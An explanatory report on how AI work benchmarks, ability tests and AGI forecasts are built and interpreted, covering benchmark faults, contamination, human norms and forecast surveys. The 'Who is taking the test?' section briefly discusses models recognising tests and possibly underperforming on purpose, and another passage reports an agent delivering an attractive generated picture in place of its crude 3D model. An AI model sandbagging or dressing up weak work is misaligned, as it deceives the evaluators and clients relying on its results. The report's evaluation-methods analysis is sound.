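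### Why one model scores 85% and 6%

In their report, published by Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham compared the two benchmarks with a third, APEX-Agents, which has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them | Mostly past freelance projects | Experts wrote them and made them harder for models |
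| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Images, video, audio and 3D models | Short text answers |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare with a professional's work | Experts compare with a freelancer's work | AI checks a list of facts |
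| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

Task length probably doesn't explain much of the gap by itself, although freelance projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks. Models won less often on longer GDPval tasks, but on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. The organisation therefore decided not to report a time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, yet its best score was less than half of GDPval's.

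Context can't explain much of the gap either, because both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the system everything it needs. Context may matter more for APEX-Agents, where the system has to find the relevant documents among files from unrelated projects.

The type of output better explains where agents succeed. On the Remote Labor Index, agents succeeded mainly at sound editing, logos, reports and charts that they could produce by writing code. They struggled with projects that required them to inspect a 3D model or play a game to see whether it worked. The Center for AI Safety notes that current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but cannot reliably transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

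Scores within GDPval also vary with the type of output. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons when the product was plain text, against 45% to 48% for PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations. One would expect a language model to do best at plain text. Attractive layouts may have influenced the graders, though Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations.

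Grading probably accounts for some of the gap, but it's hard to say how much. Both benchmarks compare the system's work with one person's and count a tie as a success. The Remote Labor Index also requires that the work be acceptable to the client, and its graders spent 11 minutes on average, compared with more than an hour for GDPval's. The ratings of GPT-5's losing work show that a change of standard can double a score. Grading some GDPval work by the Remote Labor Index's standard would show how much difference the standard makes here.

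The two sets also leave out different kinds of work that are hard to grade. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose product graders can judge in a web viewer, which rules out back-end programming, where AI systems tend to be strong. Its final projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. GDPval leaves out tasks that need proprietary software, communication with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge, all of which could be hard for AI.

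GPT-5.5's scores of 85% on GDPval and 6% on the freelance projects don't show what share of all office or remote work it can do. A firm has to weight the scores by its own mix of tasks. If 90% of its tasks resembled GDPval's and 10% resembled the freelance projects, the weighted average would be 77%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 14%.

### From a score to savings

The best argument for work samples is that their content is plainly relevant to the job. Professionals rated how well the public GDPval tasks represent their occupation, and the average was 4.5 out of 5. By contrast, connecting a digit span task to accounting requires a theory of working memory.

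A firm can also translate the score into time or money. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who lets a model try a task once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − success rate) × professional's time

A professional takes 404 minutes on average to do one of the public tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes per task, which is 90 times as fast as the professional, and succeeds 39% of the time. If the professional reviews GPT-5's attempt and does the task over when it fails, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Using GPT-5 this way makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast as before.

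If GPT-5.5 worked at the same speed and its 84.9% counted as the success rate, the professional would work 2.3 times as fast. A model that never failed would raise this to only 3.6 times, unless the professional spent less time on review. The formula leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes that the review misses. It also counts every loss to a human as work the professional must redo, although much of GPT-5's losing work was acceptable.

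These estimates are averages across 44 occupations, but a firm usually wants to know about one. The public set has only five tasks per occupation. If a system succeeded on four of them, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The tasks also cover little of the work in each occupation. All 220 together touch on 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted, or 14%.

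### Complete instructions and disagreeing graders

GDPval tasks come with much better instructions than most work does. An accountant's client may send a box of receipts and ask whether everything is all right, in which case deciding what to do is a large part of the job. Graders considered 89% of GDPval tasks well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues also tried shorter requests, 42% as long on average, that left out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on these, particularly because it had trouble working out the context.

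In the three benchmarks in the table, the system also receives one request and is graded on one response, without feedback from the client. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores rise, but think workers would spend more of their time delegating tasks and checking the results.

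Scores also depend on who does the grading. On GDPval, two experts agreed 71% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins, on a measure that gives half credit when only one of them calls a tie. Agreement on the Remote Labor Index was 94.4%, partly because the scores were so low. Two graders who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree on about 94% of them, because both would reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work gets more complex. They also audited the apparent successes to remove false ones, and this audit is better evidence for the scores reported at launch than the agreement rate is.

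Replacing human graders with AI would make testing cheaper, but it can distort the results. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to accept about the same share of older models' work as human graders did, around 3%. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge that doesn't open the 3D file won't detect that the picture wasn't made from the model. The automated judge still ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it is more useful for tracking progress than for estimating how much work AI can do.

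### Why a system fails a work sample

A low score on a work sample doesn't show what the system lacks. In GDPval, over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues removed them by telling the model to check its work, including by converting each page to an image and looking at it. These instructions raised the model's win rate by five percentage points, so it had lost some of the earlier comparisons because it hadn't checked its work, rather than because of poor accounting or legal reasoning.

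Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures on the Remote Labor Index to weaknesses in the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues had scored, including visual processing. In particular, agents often couldn't check and correct their own work. The explanation is plausible, and the Center for AI Safety later found that adding the critic agent improved results. But Mazeika and colleagues based it on graders' comments, and did not measure each agent's visual ability and test whether it predicted which projects the agent would fail. An agent that delivers a badly drawn floor plan may have misread the sketch, or read it correctly but been unable to use the drawing program.

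A cognitive test could separate these explanations if it measured the right ability in machines. It would also be useful for new kinds of work that have no samples yet. Both uses depend on evidence that ability scores predict work performance.

### Do ability scores predict work scores?

There is little evidence. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 include six models with scores on both GDPval and more academic tests. Of the more academic tests, FrontierMath is the closest to an ability test, although it also requires much mathematical knowledge. BrowseComp tests whether a system can find obscure information on the web.

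| Model | GDPval | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 51.7% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 47.6% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% | 52.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% | 50.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 43.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 36.9% | 85.9% |

GDPval's ranking of the six models correlates 0.71 with FrontierMath's and about zero (−0.03) with BrowseComp's. About 7% of random rankings would match GDPval's at least as well as FrontierMath's does. The models are also far from independent, since four of them are the ordinary and Pro versions of two OpenAI models. The Pro versions are better at mathematics and searching but did slightly worse on GDPval.

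The results in OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra are similarly mixed. Astra leads on both abstract puzzles and AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists as a test of professional work. But GPT-5.6 Sol beats Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2, by 92.5% to 90.4%, and loses to it on AutomationBench, by 18.1% to 26.9%.

Even a strong correlation in such tables could arise just because newer and larger models are generally better. A firm couldn't use it to predict which of two current models will do its work better. The task-by-task predictions of Zhou and colleagues are closer to what the firm needs, but they are for benchmark questions rather than paid work.

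The link to results inside firms is weaker still. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated time savings from success rates and reviewing times, and did not observe them in a workplace. Brand and Burnham reasonably expect progress on the benchmarks to go with practical usefulness, but they present no data from firms to test this. A test would need records of how much AI work firms' staff accepted, corrected or threw away, for systems whose ability scores were already known.

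## What a validated battery would take and why none exists

One of the last steps in validating a battery would be to match ability scores with records of AI work. Before that, someone would have to choose the abilities, write and check the items, keep them secret, test a sample of people, and put people and machines on one scale. Publishers of human tests have done most of this many times, but AI systems, unlike people, come out in new versions every few months.

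### A study of moderate size

Suppose a research institute wants to measure 12 abilities that office workers use, such as written comprehension and problem sensitivity. It drafts 1,200 items and expects to throw out 40%, which leaves 720, or 60 per ability. Answering all of them would take one person 24 hours, at two minutes per item. The institute therefore gives each of 3,000 working adults only 60 items, five per ability, so each item gets 250 answers. Five items are too few to measure one person's ability well, but setting norms requires only the spread of ability across the workforce. Statistical models can estimate that spread from many short tests.

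Next, 60 AI systems answer each of the 720 items five times, because their answers vary from run to run. Finally, 20 of these systems each complete 200 pieces of work from ten occupations, and two experts grade each piece.

| | This study | Norming of the Wechsler scale, fourth edition |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 12 | 15 |
| People | 3,000 working adults | 2,200 people aged 16 to 90 |
| Testing per person | 60 of 720 items, in about two hours | All core tests, one-to-one with an examiner |
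| AI systems | 60 | None |
| Graded work | 4,000 pieces | None |
| Time before replacement | Perhaps a year or two | 16 years, until the fifth edition in 2024 |

The human part is only somewhat larger than what the Wechsler publisher did. Items, participants and grading would cost about $2 million in total if each item costs $500 to write and check, each participant costs $200 to recruit and pay, and each expert grader spends an hour, at $100, on each piece of work. Staff and computing would add to that. These prices are guesses, but a large AI company or the governments that fund the OECD could afford even five times as much.

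### From job analysis to items

The institute could take the abilities to test from O\*NET and weight them by how many workers need them. But job analysts leave out abilities that every worker has, such as common sense. Notes on why AI work failed could fill part of that gap. Graders of the Remote Labor Index, for example, noticed that agents often couldn't check their own work.

The OECD argues that human abilities are relatively fixed over time, so a framework based on them stays stable while AI changes. This is probably true of the list of abilities, but the weight given to each may still shift. If AI takes over drafting reports, for example, people will spend more of their time checking them.

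Writing good items is harder. SWE-bench tests AI systems on real software problems. A system receives a bug description and the program's code, and it passes if its fix satisfies automatic checks that it can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

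More than a third of the 138 tasks had checks that required details missing from the description. One check required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Almost a fifth had checks for features not included in the description.

OpenAI recommended switching to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. Later in 2026 it audited that set too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation, according to its report *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. FrontierMath had similar problems, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted its questions. An AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and the corrected version of June 2026 changed or removed more questions than the review had flagged.

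| Benchmark | Items in the set | Items examined closely | Faulty items | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 | 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 286 | 200 (AI agents and a researcher) or 249 (engineers) | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | Whole set | 147 | 42% |

Faulty items distort high scores most. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit, so the leading system failed about 96 problems. At least 82 problems were faulty, and these could have accounted for most of its failures. Both coding audits also examined only items that already looked suspicious. They could easily have missed an item that accepts wrong answers, because systems pass it and nobody investigates. An auditor should therefore also examine a random sample of the items that systems pass.

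Answer keys can be doubtful even for questions that need no specialist knowledge. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that people who answered items from nine common AI benchmarks agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time on average. Careless participants probably caused some of the disagreement, but some items depend on judgements on which sensible people differ.

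Wrong answer keys are easier to find in a battery of working skills than in FrontierMath. If the people who do best on the rest of a test tend to fail one item, the key to that item is probably wrong, and 250 answers are enough to show this pattern. This method isn't practical for FrontierMath, because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The institute may therefore discard fewer than the 40% of items it expects to.

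### Keeping the items secret

SWE-bench's problems come from public code, which many AI developers use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording for some of them. Gemini recited a problem's description and fix when given only its ID.

Contamination can also hide faults in a test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the checks required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, so a good programmer who didn't already know about it would have failed. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

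The institute could write its items privately, but a private item can still reach a developer. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to much of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI held at the time:

| | Private problems | Statements held by OpenAI | Solutions held by OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the set open to OpenAI | Its score on the set Epoch held back |
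|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 25% | 55% |

Epoch found neither difference in scores statistically significant, and the two differences point in opposite directions, so they give no good reason to think that OpenAI's access helped its model. One set might be harder than the other. Epoch could check this by comparing how a model from a company without access scores on the same two sets.

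Answers can also leak during the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the software's record of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

The safest arrangement would be to run each AI system on computers that the institute controls, but companies rarely hand over their best models. When a company won't, the institute has to send the test items to the company's servers under an agreement that the company won't keep them. It also has to retire those items after a few rounds of testing and keep paying for new ones.

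### Finding people to compare with

Only about a third of the language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed compare results with people, and many of those comparisons are weak. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that documented small or convenience samples, people and models tested on different items, and results without margins of error. A convenience sample consists of whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers.

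A large sample isn't necessarily representative. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compared models with 603,322 people who had filled in a personality questionnaire online. People who choose to fill in such a questionnaire may differ from the rest of the population, and recruiting more of them wouldn't correct for that. The paper presents the comparison as descriptive and does not assume that the questionnaire measures the same thing in models and people.

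Better reporting would at least show which human baselines deserve trust. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why.

Some researchers hope to save money by using language models instead of human participants. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tried this with Lithuanian-language questionnaires from organisational psychology. On a work engagement questionnaire, some models' answers seemed to have the same structure as people's by the usual measure of similarity. But for 10 of the 37 models, the similarity was no greater than chance, as estimated by shuffling the questions. The paper concludes that models are useful for cheap pilot studies but can't replace human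 samples.

Romero and colleagues set language models an easier task. They collected tests with published human results for each item, gave a model the success rate of one group, such as younger participants, and had it estimate the rate for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a set of short reasoning tests, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points from assuming that everyone would do as well as the group.

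On TIMSS, an international test of schoolchildren, the method had average errors of 12 to 16 points. The models' estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the groups' own unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse. The researchers also want to estimate success rates for the whole world population, but nobody has the data to check those estimates. They note that there are few public human results for individual test items that include details of who took the test.

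The dependable approach is to recruit and test real workers, preferably under supervision so that they can't consult a chatbot. But a sample of 3,000 would include only about 30 people from an occupation that employs 1% of workers, which is enough to help represent the workforce but too few to set norms for that occupation.

### One scale for people and machines

In the institute's study, the machines give 216,000 answers and the people 180,000. If item difficulty were estimated from all the answers together, the machines would have more influence than the people on which items count as hard. The institute should estimate difficulty from the people's answers alone and then place each AI system on that scale. It can drop items on which machines do much better or worse than their overall level predicts, or report those items separately.

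Romero and colleagues show why a scale needs real human data. They examined the demand levels that Zhou's group assigns to questions. Each step up was supposed to cut the number of people in the world who could succeed by a factor of about 10. Romero and colleagues estimated that the factor was about 32 for volume of work and 17 for attention, but only 5 for knowledge. For comprehension it was close to 1, so the higher levels were hardly more difficult. For social understanding the higher levels came out easier, probably because there were too few examples.

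These factors depend on the language models' estimates of world success rates, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But they are a reason not to assume that level 4 in attention is as rare among people as level 4 in comprehension. Testing 3,000 people would settle this for the lower levels, but not for an ability that one person in 100,000 has, because the sample would probably include nobody with it.

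### Who is taking the test?

Unlike a person, who is the same each time they take a test, an AI model can run with different tools, instructions and amounts of computing, and its scores change with them. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 43 points on its index at the lowest effort setting and 57 at the highest. On ARC-AGI-3, the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

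A system's score also depends on the tools it can use. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that, across many runs of several systems, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system solved. It was the only one that could search the web. Two testers can also get different scores for the same model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's own scores may differ from Epoch's because OpenAI used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems.

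No setting is the correct one, so testers need a convention. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, and a firm that buys a product will want results for that product. The institute could treat each combination of model, harness, tools and spending limit as a separate test taker and attach that description to every score. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* does part of this by giving every AI system the same $300 budget per problem. An equal budget prevents a company from buying a better score with more computing, though it doesn't make two harnesses equally good.

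A system may also recognise that it is taking a test. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2's reasoning on one problem included the remark "Hidden tests will check new behavior." This matters less for a test of ability than for a test of honesty, because people also know when they are taking an ability test, and norms are set on the assumption that they try hard. But a system might work harder in the test than in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse. The institute could hide some items among routine work and compare the error rates. A large difference would be a warning, but finding none wouldn't rule out the problem, because the system might recognise the hidden items too.

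### Too few independent machines

Many of the 60 AI systems would come from the same few companies and resemble one another, so they would count as fewer independent test takers. Survey statisticians have a formula for how many:

effective number = number of systems / (1 + (family size − 1) × similarity within a family)

Similarity runs from 0 for unrelated systems to 1 for exact copies. If the 60 systems form 12 families of five with a similarity of 0.8, the effective number of systems is 60 / 4.2, or about 14. A correlation of 0.5 between two abilities would then have a confidence interval from about zero to 0.8. With 12 abilities, the institute would have to interpret 66 correlations, all too uncertain for factor analysis.

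Recruiting more systems won't help much, because few organisations train large models from scratch. But researchers can experiment on machines in ways they can't on people. For instance, they could limit how much earlier text a system can use and see whether its working memory score falls while its vocabulary score stays the same. If both scores fell equally, the tests would probably not be measuring separate abilities. Such experiments need only a few models, although the results may not hold for models with a different design.

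### Linking scores to work

Twenty systems are also too few to establish how well overall scores predict overall performance at work. Even if the systems were independent, an observed correlation of 0.5 could plausibly reflect a true value anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8.

The 4,000 graded pieces of work are more informative when analyzed individually. If the battery shows that a system is good at arithmetic but poor at noticing problems, the system should do well on routine accounts and badly on accounts that contain an error nobody has mentioned. The institute can make thousands of such predictions and check whether they are more accurate than simply assuming the system will succeed at its usual rate.

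This takes time, and companies may replace the systems before the graders finish. The institute can benefit from this by publishing its prediction rule first and applying it to each new system as it comes out. Correctly predicting the work of systems that didn't exist when the researchers wrote the rule would be better evidence than a close fit to old ones.

### Benchmarks that last a year

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems can take experts weeks, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro raised the record to 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later raised it to 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

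The last score on Tier 4 isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed another seven. If systems couldn't get credit for any of these 19, the highest possible score on the old version was about 62%. These changes may therefore explain part of the jump from 38% to 98%, although most of it must be real progress.

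At this pace, a benchmark can saturate before an 18-month validation study is over. But saturation matters less for a test with human norms than for one meant to rank the newest models. If a system answers every reading item correctly, including those that only 1% of adults can answer, the institute can report that it outperforms nearly all workers on such items and turn to abilities where that isn't so. Further reading tests would then be useful only for detecting rare mistakes, which takes many more items.

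Contamination can make test items unusable even if they never saturate, so the institute has to replace them without changing what a score means. Test publishers call this equating. One method is to randomly assign people to two groups and give one group the old form and the other the new form. Suppose the groups average 60% on the old form and 54% on the new. Since the groups are equally able on average, the new form is harder. Under the simple item response model, if the items within each form are about equally difficult, a system that scored 80% on the old form should score about 76% on the new one, so a score of 80% on the new form would be a real improvement.

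People are a much more stable reference point for this comparison than machines. Average scores on human intelligence tests rose by roughly three IQ points per decade in many countries during the 20th century, slowly enough for publishers to keep the same norms for years. AI systems can change more than that between two versions of a test.

Developers of frontier benchmarks usually give up any fixed point of this kind when they replace a benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them (3%). A computer program checks the proofs, so there is no answer key that could contain errors. The benchmark can show whether AI adds to mathematics, but it can't rank a system among working adults because there is no human baseline for problems that nobody had solved.

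### Who pays for the tests

OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell AI models and also work on the tests used to measure them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, built GDPval and audited both SWE-bench sets, and Google DeepMind designed the most detailed plan for human norms. These companies have the money and the access to models that good tests need, and OpenAI published faults in two benchmarks it had recommended. But a company also gains when the public stops counting problems that its models fail, or adopts tests on which they do well. Publishers of human tests have a commercial interest too, because they want to sell their tests, but the people who take the tests don't own the publisher.

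An independent institute could charge developers for testing without letting them choose or keep the test items, much as a laboratory charges a manufacturer for a safety test. It would still need public money at first, because a company has little reason to pay for a test that might show its product performing worse than a typical clerk.

University researchers can publish a new benchmark as soon as it produces interesting scores, while a validation study takes longer and may report on models that nobody uses any more. This probably helps explain why hundreds of benchmarks exist but so few have had validation studies.

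### Cost or principle?

Enough money would remove most of these obstacles by paying for better items and their replacements, a representative sample and expert graders. Governments and companies already fund many studies at least as large as the $2 million one, though someone would have to pay for parts of it again every year or two.

More funding cannot produce a hundred unrelated AI systems, or show in advance that a test of reasoning will still measure reasoning in a system with a new design. The second limit is more serious. Next year's AI system may solve the same items by a different method, so the evidence for an AI battery will always need renewing. Publishers of human tests can reasonably rely on old evidence because next year's adults will have the same kind of brain as this year's.

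Measurement invariance is also a problem of principle, but it limits what the institute may claim more than what it can build. Without it, the institute could still report percentiles on the tasks and predictions about work, which would satisfy most employers. These results would be less satisfactory to people who want to know whether a machine has general intelligence in the cognitive sense.

None of this makes a useful battery impossible. More likely, none exists because no organisation has taken on every step. Google DeepMind has a design but no results, the OECD has occupations and ratings but no tests of its own, and OpenAI has graded work but no ability scores to go with it.

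### Plans for new tests

The OECD has the clearest public plan. It wants a testing programme that would give independent results where existing benchmarks are inadequate, starting with a workshop in 2026 and test development in 2027. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that the workshop took place. The project's two priorities for 2026 in the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* are to update the ratings and link them to job tasks, not to develop new tests. The project held a conference session on 1 April, but the OECD's *AI's Implications for work* (2026) describes the session as being about occupations. In May the project published its measure of exposure to AI, and in June its web page listed no workshop.

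This suggests that the project put its effort into applying the existing ratings. It doesn't prove that the plan has lapsed, because the OECD could have held a small meeting without announcing it. Test development is not due to start until 2027. Even if it starts on time, a battery with human norms and evidence about work is unlikely to be ready before 2028.

Google DeepMind says it is working with academics on private tests for its ten faculties, but it has not published norms from a representative sample. OpenAI has promised more privately written benchmarks and asked others to help. It is modeling them on GDPval, so they will probably be better work samples rather than tests of separate abilities.

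## What event forecasts of general AI predict

People can check a forecast only if they can tell whether the event has happened. The forecasting website Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it. OpenAI did not, so the question closed as "no". The question was easy to settle because it concerned a company's statement, but the answer is not evidence of how capable GPT-5 was.

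The arrival of AGI itself is much harder to recognise. In October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers about a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% believed that such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is small, so 22.3% is only 23 people. But the researchers disagreed about whether AGI already existed even though the survey gave them all the same definition. Without an accepted test, each forecaster has to choose a substitute event, and the forecast date depends on that choice.

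### Two lists of tasks on Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI, each with more than 1,800 forecasters. Each requires a single system to meet four criteria. The first originally asked about "artificial general intelligence" and now asks about "weakly general AI". Its criteria appear in an old copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The second asks about the "first general AI system", and its criteria also appear in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on the prediction market Manifold.

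| Kind of test | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, whose judges try to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret | At least 75% in every MMLU subject and 90% on average |
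| Problem solving | The 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages | 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark |
| Control | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a model car from instructions |

The system also has to be unified, so a developer can't simply join four specialised programs together. For example, it must be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question and report its progress in the game.

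AI systems passed some of these thresholds years ago. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 on SAT mathematics, above the required 600, and 87.5% on Winogrande, a large set of Winograd schemas. Later models have almost certainly passed the required 90% on Winogrande. But the SAT criterion also requires the system to have trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, which outsiders can't check for a commercial model.

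The best models have averaged above 90% on MMLU since 2024, but reaching 75% in all 57 subjects may be harder than one would expect from that average. Aryo Gema and colleagues reported in 2024 that 57% of the virology questions they examined contained errors. A system could therefore answer virology questions correctly and still miss the threshold because the answer key is wrong. A separate Metaculus question about MMLU, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), was still open in November 2025.

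Other criteria have become obsolete without anyone meeting them. The Loebner contest ended around 2020 without anyone winning its silver prize, so a ruling on that criterion now has to rely on a comparable test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four criteria for weakly general AI because it is the only adversarial one. Critics have also noticed that judges can easily identify a commercial chatbot, however intelligent, by asking for something its developer's rules forbid and seeing it refuse.

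The game and the model car are less like ordinary chatbot tests. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it could solve the puzzles in Montezuma's Revenge, but that game also requires well-timed jumps, whereas the ARC games wait for the player to move. The model car may be the hardest requirement in the second question, since the OECD's experts rated AI's ability to manipulate objects at only level 2 of 5 in 2024.

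A system might meet all four criteria without being generally intelligent. Critics object that a developer could train it on these particular tasks. News reports can hide this problem by describing the event too broadly. The question lists four tasks that a typical college graduate would find easy, but The Decoder, for instance, described weakly general AI as a system able to do everything such a graduate finds easy.

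On 26 October 2026, Metaculus's median forecasts were 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the first general AI system. Three months earlier, they were August 2028 and October 2032. The Decoder once reported that the median for weakly general AI had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 has passed, and the Metaculus question is still open.

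For weakly general AI, forecasters collectively put the middle half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. They gave about a one-in-four chance that somebody had already publicly described a qualifying system. This is possible because the question uses the date of the first public description, even if people accept the system only later. If people dispute a claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. Some of the early dates may also come from old predictions that nobody has updated.

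### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

AI Impacts, a research group in California, asks AI researchers to forecast events without specifying a test for whether they have happened. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. Some forecast "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", defined as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

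The 1,714 answers about tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047. The 774 answers about occupations gave a 50% chance by 2116.

The order of these dates is odd. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers' forecast for occupations is 69 years later than their forecast for tasks. Each researcher answered only one of the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves to produce this result. The survey assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups are also unlikely to explain such a large gap.

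*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, offers a simple explanation, which is that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. (The review discloses that language models drafted most of its text.) This explanation doesn't fit the question's wording, which is about whether machines "could be built", whether or not firms use them. But some respondents may have misread the question in the same way.

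Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, mention two other differences. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the tasks question. The occupations question followed several questions about particular occupations, and thinking about a surgeon's day may remind people of parts of the job that they overlook when they read "every task". Grace and colleagues don't claim that these differences explain the whole gap.

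The gap is also much smaller for early dates. The forecast chance reached 10% in 2027 for machines doing every task and in 2037 for machines doing every occupation. The two groups therefore disagreed less about whether the event could come soon than about how late it might come.

Part of the difference in the 50% dates may come from the method. Half of the people who forecast the tasks event gave the years by which they expected it to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the rest gave the chance of it happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. It used the same two formats for occupations. The 50% date for occupations was 93 years away, so it probably depends partly on extending curves well beyond the 40-year limit of the second format. Sarma and colleagues say that such changes of format can move a date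 by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

A later survey by AI Impacts, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, produced the same pattern. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 50% date was 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. Both dates had moved earlier, but they were still 56 years apart, and AI Impacts couldn't fully explain the gap. Only 10% of invited researchers responded, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws on. The researchers' answers also predate GPT-5 and everything since, so 2042 is not their current estimate.

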